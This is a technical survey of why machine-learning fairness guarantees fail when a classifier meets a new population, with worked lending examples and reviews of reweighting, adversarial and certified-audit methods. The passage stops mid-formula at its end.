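A hospital that can test only on its own patients might choose the model with the smallest fairness gap among them. Across 42 combinations of new data, diagnosis and attribute, this did worse on average than choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group. The best training method was a form of adversarial training applied to those features. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but 42 combinations can't support such a figure. It must come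 from their thousand random resamples of the data, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The finding still fits the intensive care example, where a near-perfect score on the original data was a poor guide to results on new data.

These shifts were also mixtures. Tests found significant differences between the collections in the images and in how common each disease was, both overall and within most demographic groups. The researchers also rebalanced their test images so that every combination of age and race had equal numbers of patients and the same rate of disease. Some gaps shrank, while others remained large. Asiaee and Aryan showed that a change in disease rates alone leaves each group's error rates unchanged, so it could not have shrunk the gaps. They more likely shrank because the rebalancing also gave each racial group the same mix of ages.

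Developers of medical software may never see such changes. According to Yang and colleagues, in 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration did not require clinical AI models to be tested on outside data and relied on developers' own assessments.

### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Changing the style of a picture can create a much bigger shift than moving between hospitals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 faces from photographs, art, cartoons and sketches for *Face4FairShifts*. At least three people labelled each face for traits such as age, sex and race. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on three of the styles to predict whether a face was elderly, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this with each style held out in turn.

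Six recent methods designed to stay fair in unseen settings had average equalised odds gaps of 13 to 15 points between men and women, and about 15 to 18 points between Black people and everyone else. All six had smaller gaps on an older pair of photograph collections that look much more alike. This suggests that a bigger visual change makes the methods less fair, but the data sets also differ in other ways, and the comparison does not follow one classifier before and after a shift. The link between age and group also varied from style to style, so covariate shift was not the only change.

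Smaller changes to a picture can also affect groups unequally. In *FairSAM*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies degraded by noise, snow, fog or motion blur. They measured how much more accuracy one group lost than another, and developed a training method that reduces this difference. Their measure differs from the equal opportunity gap in two ways. It compares losses of accuracy rather than levels, so it would be zero if accuracy fell from 95% to 85% in one group and from 90% to 80% in another, although the groups would still be five points apart. It also includes errors on people with Y = 0, whereas the equal opportunity gap counts only errors on people with Y = 1.

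### When past decisions choose the training data

A lender can face a shift without entering a new market. If its training data cover only past borrowers, they are the source population, while the target population is all applicants. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens if the lender equalises true positive rates across groups of past borrowers.

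In the two-band example, before any shift, each group of 1,000 applicants has 400 repayers with high incomes and 100 with low incomes. The rule that accepts only high-income applicants therefore has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups.

Suppose a loan officer used to lend to everyone in group 0, but in group 1 only to people with high incomes and a random quarter of those with low incomes. Among past borrowers, the rule's true positive rate is 400/500 = 80% in group 0 and 400/425 = 94% in group 1. The cheapest way for the lender to close this apparent 14-point gap is to refuse a random 15% of group 1's high-income applicants.

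| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers among past borrowers | 500 | 425 |
| Repayers among all applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Repayers accepted after the correction | 400 | 340 |
| True positive rate, past borrowers | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate, all applicants | 80% | 68% |

The correction creates a 12-point gap where there was none, and it hurts group 1, which the loan officer had treated more harshly. The officer had already turned down most of the group 1 applicants who would have repaid but are refused by the rule. They were therefore missing from the data, which made the rule look too generous to group 1.

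Kallus and Zhou call the remaining inequality residual unfairness, and describe the loan officer as giving one group more benefit of the doubt. They proved that, under certain conditions, the group given less benefit of the doubt is the one harmed. In the simplest case, creditworthy people in the training data have lower scores than all creditworthy applicants in the favoured group, and higher scores in the other group. A sensible lender would rarely produce that pattern, because it prefers high scores in every group. But a weaker condition is enough. If moving from past borrowers to all applicants lowers the true positive rate more in one group than in the other at every relevant threshold, that group ends up worse off.

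One simulation used 100,000 loan applicants, whose records showed their bank accounts and missed payments. Past lenders had approved people with better records more often. When a lender equalised the two groups' true positive rates among past borrowers, at any level between 58% and 95%, the disadvantaged group had a lower true positive rate among all applicants.

This is covariate shift as long as past decisions depended only on the recorded features, the group and chance. Applicants with a given record and group would then repay at the same rate whether or not they got a loan. The assumption fails if the loan officer also judged people by an unrecorded interview. It can also fail if the most creditworthy applicants took offers from other lenders.

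Kallus and Zhou then studied the New York police's stops and searches of pedestrians. They trained a model on records of stops to predict whether a search would find no weapon. Here Y = 1 means the person is innocent, and acceptance means the police leave them alone. Hardt and colleagues' method equalised the share of innocent people the model flags across groups. Kallus and Zhou estimated what that share would be if the police applied the model to the city's whole population.

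| Group | Innocent people targeted, among those stopped | Innocent people targeted, whole city (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The largest gap between groups in the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged grew from zero to nine percentage points, and every other group had a higher rate than white people. Enforcing equalised odds instead gave a gap of seven points in that share and ten points in the share of armed people missed.

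The citywide figures are estimates, because police did not search everyone in the city. Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to stops from racial groups and police precincts that were underrepresented in the records relative to the census. They had to assume that, within each precinct and racial group, residents in general resemble the people whom officers stopped, even in the behaviour that officers cited as grounds for suspicion. That is hard to believe, since officers presumably stopped people who seemed unusual, so the direction of the result is more persuasive than its size.

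### When the classifier changes the outcome

A classifier's fairness guarantee can also fail when the applicants stay the same, because decisions based on its predictions can change the outcomes it predicts. A doctor who learns that a patient is at high risk may prevent the illness, and a loan can change what happens to the borrower. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) showed how such changes affect equalised odds.

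In the simulated example, Y = 1 means that an applicant becomes a homeowner within a set time. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming one by ten. Without a loan, 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. Lenders originally approve 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants, regardless of sex. In group 1, which is one of the two sexes, 60% of people have high incomes, compared with 80% of the other sex.

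The predictor in this example is worthless because it selects applicants by a feature that is noise. It picks 31% of each group at random, so its true and false positive rates are both 31% in each group, and it satisfies equalised odds. Suppose lenders then start approving everyone it selects from group 1, perhaps as a form of affirmative action. Based on the probabilities Mishler and Dalmasso give, 91% of the selected people in group 1 would become homeowners, compared with 75% of the rest.

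| After lenders start using the predictor | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 31% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 14% |

The predictor now seems to work in group 1, because the loans it led to helped produce the outcomes it predicted. The equal opportunity gap is about 4 points, and the gap in false positive rates is 17 points. This is concept shift rather than covariate shift, because the probability of Y given X and A has changed while the applicants' records have not.

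The general reason is that observed outcomes depend on the decision. Among people with a given record, the share with Y = 1 is an average of the share if they get a loan and the share if they don't, weighted by how often lenders approve such people. If lenders approve more of them, the average changes, and the error rates usually change too. The effect can grow as lenders rely more on the classifier. Demographic parity is unaffected because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

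Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining Y by what would happen under a fixed decision, for example whether the applicant would become a homeowner without a loan. In their example, Y doesn't depend on what lenders do, so a classifier with equal error rates under this definition keeps them. The lender in the earlier examples already follows this advice, because Y = 1 there means that the applicant would repay if accepted. But nobody observes such outcomes for everyone. To estimate them from past decisions, a lender has to assume that it knows every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which brings back the problem of the loan officer's interview.

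### Why some gaps did not grow

Yang and colleagues split the gap in a new population into parts, and the same arithmetic applies to all these studies:

target gap = source gap + change in group a's rate − change in group b's rate.

Each gap is group a's rate minus group b's, so it can be negative. Kallus and Zhou derived the same formula for a classifier whose source gap is zero. Post-processing and constrained training control only the source gap. The other two terms depend on how the new population differs from the old one. The gap stays the same if both groups' rates change by the same amount.

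That may be what happened in the census data between 2014 and 2018, when the same economy affected everyone. Moving a classifier to a single other state or hospital is more likely to change one group's mix of records but not the other's.

The formula also explains why corrected classifiers can look fragile. If an uncorrected classifier disadvantages group b, a shift that favours group b can narrow its gap. A corrected classifier starts with no gap, so any change that affects the groups unequally widens it, whichever group the change favours. In the intensive care study, the uncorrected model's equalised odds gap happened to be about as wide in the cardiac units as in the general units, while the corrected model's gap could only grow.

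Correcting a gap between groups can still reduce the gap after the population shifts. If a classifier has a gap of 30 points and a shift changes the two groups' rates by amounts that differ by 5 points, the gap in the target population is 25 or 35 points without a correction. With a correction, it is 5 points, provided the correction doesn't alter how the groups respond to the shift. The correction does harm when the source gap is small compared with the effect of the shift, or when the source gap itself comes from how past decisions selected the data.

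## Correcting the classifier with unlabelled data from the new population

A lender that assumes covariate shift can combine its new applicants' records with the outcomes of past applicants. It can then estimate the new gap between groups and adjust its classifier before the first new loan falls due.

### Reweighting past applicants

The standard method, importance weighting, counts each past applicant w times, where w is the density ratio for that person's record. The weighted sample has the same mix of records as the new applicants. In the two-band example, the share of group 1 with high incomes fell from a half to a fifth, so w is 0.4 in the high band and 1.6 in the low band.

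| Group 1, per 1,000 past applicants | Count | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band, repaid | 400 | 0.4 | 160 |
| High band, defaulted | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Low band, repaid | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Low band, defaulted | 400 | 1.6 | 640 |

The classifier accepts the high band, so its estimated true positive rate is 160/320 = 50% and its estimated false positive rate is 40/680 = 5.9%. Both equal the actual rates after the shift, although the lender has used no outcomes from the new population.

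With many features, the lender can't simply count people in bands. It can instead train a model to guess whether a record comes from an old or a new applicant, as Ulichney and Coston (2026) do in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. If the model gives a record probability g of being new, then

w = g/(1 − g) × (number of old records)/(number of new records).

With 1,000 old and 1,000 new records from group 1, the high band contains 500 old and 200 new ones. A good model therefore gives g = 2/7 there, and w = 0.4.

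The lender can use the weighted data in place of the original data in any of the earlier methods. For post-processing, it puts weighted counts into the linear program. For Agarwal and colleagues' method, it multiplies each applicant's training weight by w.

### What it costs to restore the rate

Once the lender knows that group 1's true positive rate has fallen to 50%, it can raise the rate back to 80% by accepting a random 60% of the low band. That adds 96 repayers to the 160 it already accepts, for 256 out of 320. It also adds 384 defaulters, which raises the false positive rate from 5.9% to 62%. Group 0's false positive rate is still 20%, so the correction satisfies equal opportunity but opens a 42-point gap in false positive rates.

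The table gives the lender's profit from 1,000 applicants in each group, if a default again costs twice what a repaid loan earns.

| | True positive rates (groups 0, 1) | False positive rates (groups 0, 1) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80%, 50% | 20%, 5.9% | 280 |
| Accept 60% of group 1's low band | 80%, 80% | 20%, 62% | −392 |
| Refuse 3/8 of group 0's high band | 50%, 50% | 12.5%, 5.9% | 205 |

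A lender that minimises its losses would level down, refusing 150 creditworthy people in group 0 and helping nobody in group 1. If levelling down were forbidden, the lender would have to approve extra borrowers, four in five of whom would default. With reweighting, the lender can measure the gap but can't distinguish the 160 repayers in the low band from the 640 defaulters. Only new features could make that possible, so here the money is better spent on collecting them than on either correction.

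### When the weights fail

Reweighting can't represent new applicants who are unlike any in the old data. If every past applicant had a recorded income but a tenth of the new applicants don't, the estimate describes only the other nine tenths.

Even with full overlap, large weights make estimates unreliable, because a few people count for many. A weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample of size

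(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For group 1's 500 past repayers, this effective sample size is 320²/320 = 320. The loss is modest because no weight exceeds 1.6.

Weighting past applicants by the density ratio reduces the effective sample size, and the loss grows quickly with larger shifts. Suppose a feature x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both populations, with mean 0 among past applicants and d among new ones. The density ratio is then exp(dx − d²/2). Among past applicants, its average is 1 and the average of its square is exp(d²), so the effective sample is about exp(−d²) of the original. With 10,000 past applicants, the lender would have the equivalent of about 3,700 at d = 1 and 180 at d = 2.

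Small shifts in many features add up to a large one. If 16 independent features each move by half a standard deviation, the combined effect equals that of a single feature with d = 2, and the lender loses 98% of the sample. A wider spread is worse still, because if a feature's standard deviation is at least 1.42 times as large among new applicants as among old ones, the average squared weight is infinite. A handful of unusual people can then dominate the estimate, however many records the lender has.

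In practice the lender must also estimate the weights, and theory is of limited help. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. The ratio for two shifted normal distributions is unbounded, since exp(dx − d²/2) keeps growing with x.

One remedy is to move the weights part of the way back towards 1. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out how far to move them when only the groups' shares of the population change. In the paper's example, a minority makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the target population. With 1,000 records, the paper's formula implies that full weighting raises the variance term in its error bound by 44%. Weighting as if the minority made up 20% raises that term by only 11% and removes three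 quarters of the term that comes from training on the wrong mix of groups. Full weighting is best only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

This remedy is meant for training an accurate model, and it can mislead a lender that wants to measure a gap. In the two-band example, moving the weights halfway back gives 0.7 and 1.3. The estimated true positive rate for group 1 is then 280/410 = 68%, and the lender would estimate a gap of 12 points when the true gap is 30.

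### When only past borrowers have labels

A lender that has labels only for past borrowers must correct for its earlier lending decisions as well as for the shift. Ulichney and Coston's method divides each weight by the chance that an applicant with that record received a loan. The earlier loan officer lent to everyone in group 1 with a high income but to only a quarter of those with low incomes. Of the group's 500 past repayers, the lender therefore has labels for 400 in the high band and 25 in the low band. The low-band weight rises from 1.6 to 1.6/0.25 = 6.4, so the 25 labelled repayers count as 25 × 6.4 = 160, and the estimated true positive rate is again 50%. But the effective sample falls from 320 repayers with complete labels to 94.

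To limit this variance, Ulichney and Coston combine the weights with a model of the classifier's expected loss for each kind of record. They average the model's estimates over the new records, then use the weighted labelled data to correct the model's errors. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the model and the weights, so it is small if both are reasonably accurate.

They tested the method on American intensive care records, using one hospital as the source and three others, which differed in their patients' age and ethnicity, as targets. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true answer, their estimates had the least bias at all three target hospitals. With real laboratory results, they could only compare estimates, because nobody knows what a test that was never ordered would have shown.

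Their method estimates average loss rather than a gap between groups. A lender could adapt it to estimate each group's true positive rate, by estimating the share of the group's applicants who would both repay and be accepted, then dividing that by the estimated share who would repay. The result would still depend on the assumption that recorded features account for past lending decisions. In simulations where a hidden factor influenced both labels and outcomes, every method they tried became biased.

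### Training against the worst plausible labels

Rezaei and colleagues designed a method that doesn't multiply anyone's importance by a large weight. They set up a game between a predictor, which assigns each record a probability of repayment, and an adversary, which invents labels for the new applicants. The predictor tries to fit those labels well, while the adversary tries to make it fail:

minimise over predictors, maximise over adversaries: prediction loss + μ(TPR₁ − TPR₀).

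Both terms refer to the new applicants and use the adversary's labels, since the real ones don't exist yet. When the adversary labels the old records, its labels must reproduce facts about the real ones, such as the total income of all repayers. Its expected number of repayers in each group of new applicants must also match an estimate from a version of the method that ignores fairness. The lender adjusts μ until the groups' true positive rates are equal under the adversary's labels.

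Without the fairness term, the log-odds of repayment are a weighted sum of the features, divided by w. A record that is ten times as common among new applicants as among old ones therefore has its log-odds divided by ten, which turns a prediction of 80% into one of 53%. This method gives predictions closer to 50% for people who are much more common among the new applicants, whereas importance weighting relies most heavily on the few past applicants who resemble them.

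That caution protects against large prediction errors, but it doesn't guarantee equal opportunity. Equal true positive rates under the adversary's invented labels imply equal rates among real repayers only if those labels resemble the real ones in the ways that affect the rates.

The researchers tested the method on four small data sets.

| Data set | People | Features | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
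| COMPAS | 6,167 | 10 | Race |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Gender |
| Drug use | 1,885 | 11 | Race |
| Heart arrhythmia | 452 | 279 | Gender |

To create a shift, they computed each data set's first principal component, the combination of features along which people vary most. They drew 40% of the people as the source sample, favouring those with values in a chosen part of the component's range, and another 40% from the rest as the target. They tested three settings, from almost no shift to a strong one in which the source sample covered a much narrower range than the target. They repeated each setting ten times and compared the method with six others, including post-processing and ordinary importance weighting.

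Rezaei and colleagues' method had the smallest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of data set and shift. In four of those, its prediction error was also as low as the best alternative's. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing got worse as the shift grew, on both COMPAS and the German credit records described earlier.

These results are less impressive in detail. On COMPAS, the best μ was close to zero under the stronger shifts, and the same method without a fairness term did nearly as well, so the fairness term can't explain the small gap. On the drug data, the method's gap was large when the shift was weak, and the results depended heavily on the estimated density ratios. The researchers had created the shift along the first principal component, and they estimated the ratios from the first two. A lender wouldn't know where the shift was and would have to estimate the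 ratios across all the features.

### When only one group changes

In the two-band example, only group 1's records change. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, call this asymmetric covariate shift. They expect it where the training data cover one group thoroughly and another only in part, as when an advertising platform has plenty of data on large companies but little on small ones.

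A common technique does badly here. It trains a neural network whose internal features look the same for both groups of new applicants, in the hope that the network will treat them alike. If group 1's new records are unlike its old ones, the network learns to place them among group 0's records, where all the labelled examples come from group 0. It then predicts group 1's repayment from group 0's history, even if the same record implies a different chance of repayment in each group.

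Havaldar and colleagues keep the matching step but add a term for unfamiliar records. Their method minimises

loss on old labels + λ₁ × average of exp(−1/w) × uncertainty + λ₂ × distance between groups.

The last two terms use only the new records. Uncertainty means the entropy of a prediction, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Each record's uncertainty is multiplied by 0.90 if the record is ten times as common among new applicants as among old ones, by 0.37 if it is equally common in both groups, and by almost zero if it is ten times as common among old applicants. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so no single record can dominate. A second network estimates 1/w during training, so the lender doesn't need a separate density estimate.

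The researchers proved that the sampling error of this objective doesn't depend on the size or variance of the weights, as it does with importance weighting. But the objective is only an upper bound on the loss among new applicants, and the bound holds only if the true probability of each outcome is at most a fixed multiple of the predicted one. Reducing the network's uncertainty can violate that condition. If 20% of low-income applicants repay and the network becomes confident enough to predict 1%, the true probability is 20 times the prediction. Rezaei and colleagues' method instead pushes predictions for unfamiliar people towards 50%. Both methods rely on assumptions about those people's outcomes because neither has evidence about them.

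The matching step is also a poor substitute for equal opportunity. Matching the groups' feature distributions exactly would make their acceptance rates equal. But after the shift in the two-band example, the groups' base rates are 50% and 32%, so by McNamara's formula, equalised odds would require unequal acceptance rates from any classifier that predicts repayment at all. A lender that wants equal error rates can therefore match the groups only approximately.

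In tests on census incomes, crime rates, arrhythmia and drug use, again with an artificial shift, the method generally balanced error and equalised odds better than the competing methods. On census incomes, its error rate was about 15% and its equalised odds gap about 0.075. When only one group shifted, its gap on census incomes and arrhythmia was roughly half that of methods with similar accuracy, but on crime rates an ordinary neural network did about as well. All methods made fewer errors when only one group shifted than under a general shift, but their equalised odds worsened more.

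The tests also illustrate how large weights can make results unstable. On the drug data, two standard ways of estimating density ratios produced error rates with up to 20 to 40 times the new method's variance across 50 runs. Rezaei and colleagues' method, which did best in their own tests, did consistently worse here, and Havaldar and colleagues attribute this to its density estimates. Each team found its own method best on shifts it had constructed, so a lender can't conclude much from either ranking.

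### Which distributions have to match

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, asked how far a gap can grow when a classifier moves to a new population. Their bound, rewritten for true positive rates, is

target gap ≤ source gap + D₀ + D₁ + sampling term.

D₀ measures how differently group 0's repayers are distributed in the two populations. It is the largest change in the share of them that any classifier of a related type could detect. D₁ is the same for group 1. (The general bound also includes the error of the best single classifier for both populations, but that is zero here, because accepting everyone makes no mistakes about repayers.)

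In the two-band example, D₀ is zero. The share of group 1's repayers in the high band falls from 80% to 50%, so D₁ is 30 points. The source gap was zero, so the bound without its sampling term is 30 points, which equals the gap that opens. The bound weights the two distances equally, however small either group is, whereas a large change in a small group could have little effect on a comparison of whole populations.

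The bound is much weaker as a numerical guarantee. For a family of linear classifiers with a complexity of 10 and samples of 1,000 people, the sampling term is more than 300 percentage points, although no gap can exceed 100. The researchers left this term out when they plotted the bound against simulated gaps. The distances in the bound also compare people with the same outcome, so a lender can't calculate them from unlabelled records without assuming covariate shift.

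The researchers therefore assumed that a few labels were available for the target population. They trained a network with a penalty for unequal error rates and another, the "transfer head", for treating people with the same label differently in the source and target populations. The table shows the smallest gap in false positive rates they achieved, in percentage points.

| Data and direction | 50 target cases per group: without, with transfer head | 1,000 target cases per group: without, with transfer head |
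|---|---|---|
| Census, gender to race | 3.2, 2.0 | 2.7, 3.1 |
| Census, race to gender | 2.0, 0.8 | 1.5, 2.0 |
| COMPAS, gender to race | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 3.5, 1.9 | 2.8, 1.8 |

The extra penalty helped most when target labels were scarce, and on census data it no longer helped with 1,000 cases per group. However, the experiments moved between protected attributes within one data set, for example from equalising rates between men and women to equalising them between white and non-white people, so they are indirect evidence about new populations. Reporting the smallest gap at any setting also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because a lender would have to choose the setting without knowing the result.

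A lender with a few target labels can also use them to measure the gap in true positive rates. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) estimates this gap by filling in the missing labels, and tests the method in simulations with 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records.

### Records unlike any in the old data

Reweighting the old data can't help where the populations don't overlap, but An and colleagues found a way to transfer labels from old images to new ones. Their method relies on the fact that cropping a photograph or changing its colours doesn't change who is in it. If a model gives the same answer for a picture and its altered copies, and some altered copies of old pictures resemble new ones, correct labels can spread from the old pictures to the new.

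The model labels the unlabelled photographs it is confident about, trains on altered copies of them with those labels, and repeats this as it improves. Ordinary versions of this technique, known as self-training, tend to help most in groups where the model is already confident. An and colleagues therefore divide the photographs by protected attribute and assigned label, and give more weight to the categories with fewer confident labels. They also use an adversary to reduce the gap in the source data.

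They proved a bound on the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates:

average gap ≤ 2(γ + m + cR)/(c − 1).

Here γ measures the unevenness of errors in a "teacher" model that supplies the labels, m is the limit on disagreement with the teacher, and R is the share of cases in the worst category where an alteration can change the model's answer. The number c, which must exceed 3, describes how quickly alterations connect a small set of pictures to others in its category. With c = 4, γ and m at 5 points and R at 2%, the gap could be up to 12 points. The proof requires a teacher that already works fairly well in both populations. In practice the model acts as its own teacher, so the proof doesn't cover its early mistakes.

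The main test moved a gender classifier from one collection of face photographs, UTKFace, to another, FairFace, and compared error rates across racial groups. All methods in the table include the same adversarial correction on the source data.

| | Accuracy on new photographs | Average gap on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Source correction only | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| With ordinary self-training | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
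| With balanced self-training | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

The first model had an accuracy of 93.2% and a gap of 2.4 points on the original collection. Ordinary self-training recovered about half of the lost accuracy but hardly any of the lost fairness. Balancing the categories reduced the gap by more than a third. When cropping and flipping were the only alterations, the balanced method's accuracy fell to 77.3% and its gap was 4.3 points.

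An and colleagues also trained on Californian census records and tested in the other states. Their method narrowed the gap between men and women in most cases, with slightly better accuracy. They acknowledge that the method relies on well-chosen changes to the data, and their small random changes to census records worked less well than their changes to images. It isn't obvious how a lender could change a credit file without changing the chance of repayment.

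Their theory also assumes that a record determines its label, which is roughly true of faces but not of loans. In the two-band example, a model that gave everyone the more likely label would mark the whole high band as repayers and the whole low band as defaulters. Measured against those labels, the lender's classifier would have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, which would hide the real 30-point gap. A lender should instead keep the probabilities of 80% and 20%, as reweighting in effect does.

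### If the repayment probabilities have changed

Any correction that relies on density ratios can do harm if the lender wrongly assumes covariate shift. In the earlier case, where 32% of group 1's new applicants have high incomes, the true positive rate under covariate shift is 65%, and the lender can restore it to 80% by accepting a random 42% of the low band. If label shift within groups caused the change instead, the original classifier's true positive rate is still 80%, and the correction raises it to 88%. This opens an 8-point gap with group 0 and adds 271 defaults per 1,000 applicants.

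For label shift, Asiaee and Aryan likewise estimate new base rates from unlabelled records and use them to reset thresholds for demographic parity. A lender that wants equalised odds instead does not need to change its classifier.

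## Guarantees without data from the new population

A lender that plans to open in a new city has to choose a classifier before anyone there applies. It has no records from the new city to guide a reweighting of its old ones, so it must assume something about how the new applicants may differ. It can assume a limit on the size of the difference and calculate the largest gap in true positive rates between groups that is possible within that limit. Or it can assume that only certain aspects of the population will change, and look for a classifier whose error rates stay the same however those aspects change.

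### The worst gap under a limited covariate shift

Chen and colleagues used the limiting approach. They assume covariate shift, and that each group's mix of records changes by no more than a stated amount. Each group's true positive rate must then stay between a lowest value l and a highest value u, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 can't exceed

max(u₀ − l₁, u₁ − l₀).

To find l and u, the lender needs a measure of how much a group's mix has changed. For equal opportunity, Chen and colleagues use

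√( Σ r(x, a) × (new p(x | a) − old p(x | a))² ),

where r(x, a) is the probability of repaying and p(x | a) is the share of the group with record x. In the two-band example, this works out as the change in the share of the group with high incomes. That share starts at 50% in both groups, so the bound is easy to calculate.

| Largest change the lender allows for | True positive rate in either group | Largest possible gap |
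|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 77% to 83% | 6 points |
| 10 points | 73% to 86% | 13 points |
| 30 points | 50% to 94% | 44 points |

In the example, group 1's share fell by 30 points and a 30-point gap opened. A lender that had allowed for changes of up to 10 points would have expected a gap of at most 13 points, and could not have discovered the problem from its old data. A lender that had allowed for changes of up to 30 points would have expected a gap of up to 44 points. That figure is too high because the bound includes cases where group 0 gains high-income applicants while group 1 loses them, even if the same economy affects both.

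With many features, the lender can't list every possible mix. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the mix as a vector and write the true positive rate as a ratio of its projections onto two fixed directions. They get l and u from the most extreme angles the vector can reach within the permitted distance. The calculation allows types of record to have negative shares, which is impossible in practice, so the range from l to u may be wider than necessary. Chen and colleagues concede that the formula is hard to interpret.

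They also proved a simpler bound for acceptance rates. The same argument, applied to the covariance formula for true positive rates, gives

change in TPR ≤ √( TPR(1 − TPR) × Var(w | Y = 1) ) / E(w | Y = 1),

where w is the density ratio and TPR is the group's rate in the source population. In the two-band example, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.48/0.64, or 30 points, which is exactly the change that occurred. For a given set of weights, a group is most exposed when its true positive rate is near 50%. But the lender still has to guess how much the weights will vary in a population that it hasn't seen.

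Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,599,229 records from the American Community Survey. They used the same income prediction task as Ding and colleagues, but with women and men as the groups. They first ran a statistical test that scores how much each variable has shifted between two populations.

| Comparison | Score for income (the label) | Scores for the features |
|---|---|---|
| One state with another | 0.0001 | 0.03 to 0.26 for type of employer, hours, sex and race |
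| 2014 with 2018, same state | 0.1 | All below 0.01 |

Differences between states therefore looked more like covariate shift, and changes over time looked more like label shift. This helps explain why Ding and colleagues found that equal opportunity gaps varied between states but held steady from 2014 to 2018, since label shift within groups leaves true positive rates unchanged. But the scores are only relative and don't prove that either assumption held exactly.

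For shifts between states, the upper bound on the equal opportunity gap stayed above the actual gap and was tightest for accurate classifiers. The corresponding bound for demographic parity was useful only at some thresholds.

These bounds don't cover compound shifts like those Schrouff and colleagues found in medical data. A lender can't simply add a bound for covariate shift to one for label shift, because it would need to know what the population looked like between the two changes.

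### An audit of nearby populations

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proposed an audit that doesn't assume covariate shift. It searches all populations within a set distance of the lender's data and reports the widest gap it finds.

The audit uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average difference between records that we can get by pairing the people in one population with those in another. (A version with q greater than 1 averages the qth power of each difference and then takes the qth root, so large differences count for more.) The audit treats the difference between two people as infinite if their groups or labels differ. Every population within a finite distance therefore has the same group sizes and base rates as the original data, and only the distribution of X given A and Y can differ.

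Covariate shift usually changes base rates, but the audit can still cover its effect on true and false positive rates, which depend only on the distribution of X given A and Y. In the two-band example, the share of group 1's repayers with high incomes falls from 80% to 50%. A hypothetical population in which this happens but the base rate stays at 50% has the same true positive rates as the real target, and only 150 of the 2,000 people in the two groups differ from the original data. If the distance between the bands is 1, the Wasserstein distance with q = 1 is 150/2,000 = 0.075. An audit with that radius would give a worst gap of 30 points, the same as the gap in the real target.

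The algorithm, called DRUNE, first calculates how far each relevant person is from the decision boundary, using Newton's method to find the nearest point if the boundary is curved. To widen the gap by making group b worse off than group a, it can then move accepted repayers in group b just below the boundary, or refused repayers in group a just above it. It ranks these moves by how much each widens the gap per unit of distance, and makes them in order until it has used up the permitted distance. It then repeats the calculation with the groups swapped.

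For example, suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants and accepts 90% of repayers in both groups. Group b has 500 repayers, and 50 of the 450 accepted score five points above the cutoff. Nobody else scores near the cutoff. Lowering those 50 scores by five points each changes the scores by 250 points in total, or 0.125 points per applicant. Group b's true positive rate falls from 90% to 80%, so even a radius of 0.125 points allows a gap of ten percentage points between the groups.

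Fairness is harder to certify for small groups. If group b had only 50 repayers, a shift one-tenth as large would open the same gap by moving five of them.

The choice of radius therefore largely determines the result. Ehyaei and colleagues recommend a radius of

δ + α/√N,

where δ is the largest shift the lender wants to cover and N is the number of people in the sample. The term α/√N allows for sampling error, with a constant α that depends on the required confidence and the family of classifiers. A lender that expects no shift still needs this term.

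A lender can't calculate δ for a new city in advance. It could measure how far its repayers' records changed between past years, or how much they differ between cities it already serves, and use the largest distance as a guide. It also has to scale each feature, for instance by deciding how many pounds of income count as much as a year of credit history. If the new applicants differ by more than the chosen radius, the certificate no longer applies.

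Choosing a smaller radius δ may not tighten the certificate much. When some people are right next to the boundary, the extra gap grows roughly as δ^(q/(q+1)) for small δ. With q = 2, cutting δ to an eighth of its value reduces the extra gap only to about a quarter of its previous size. If there is an empty margin around the boundary, the extra gap grows at most as δ^q, so a small radius gives much better protection.

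Ehyaei and colleagues first showed why a single measurement of fairness is unreliable. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of eight data sets and found that fairness measures varied widely between samples even when the model stayed the same. They then tested the audit on home equity credit applications. In each of 10,000 trials, they trained a model on 1,000 applications and ran the audit with a radius of 0.01 and q = 2. The worst-case figure was usually higher than the model's unfairness on the full data set, as intended.

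That test covers only sampling error, because the samples and the full data set come from the same population. It doesn't show whether 0.01 would be a sensible radius for another city or for a recession.

### Guarantees for changing group shares

Taturyan and colleagues instead consider a single kind of change and allow it to be large. For equal opportunity, they let each group's share of the people with Y = 1 vary but assume that the distribution of X given Y and group stays the same. The gap then can't change, but the overall true positive rate can, and their method, STABLE, is designed to keep that rate close to a target level t.

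The method trains 30 models on versions of the data with different group shares, then combines their predictions in a weighted average. It chooses the weights to keep the error low while limiting the average of

(overall TPR − t)²

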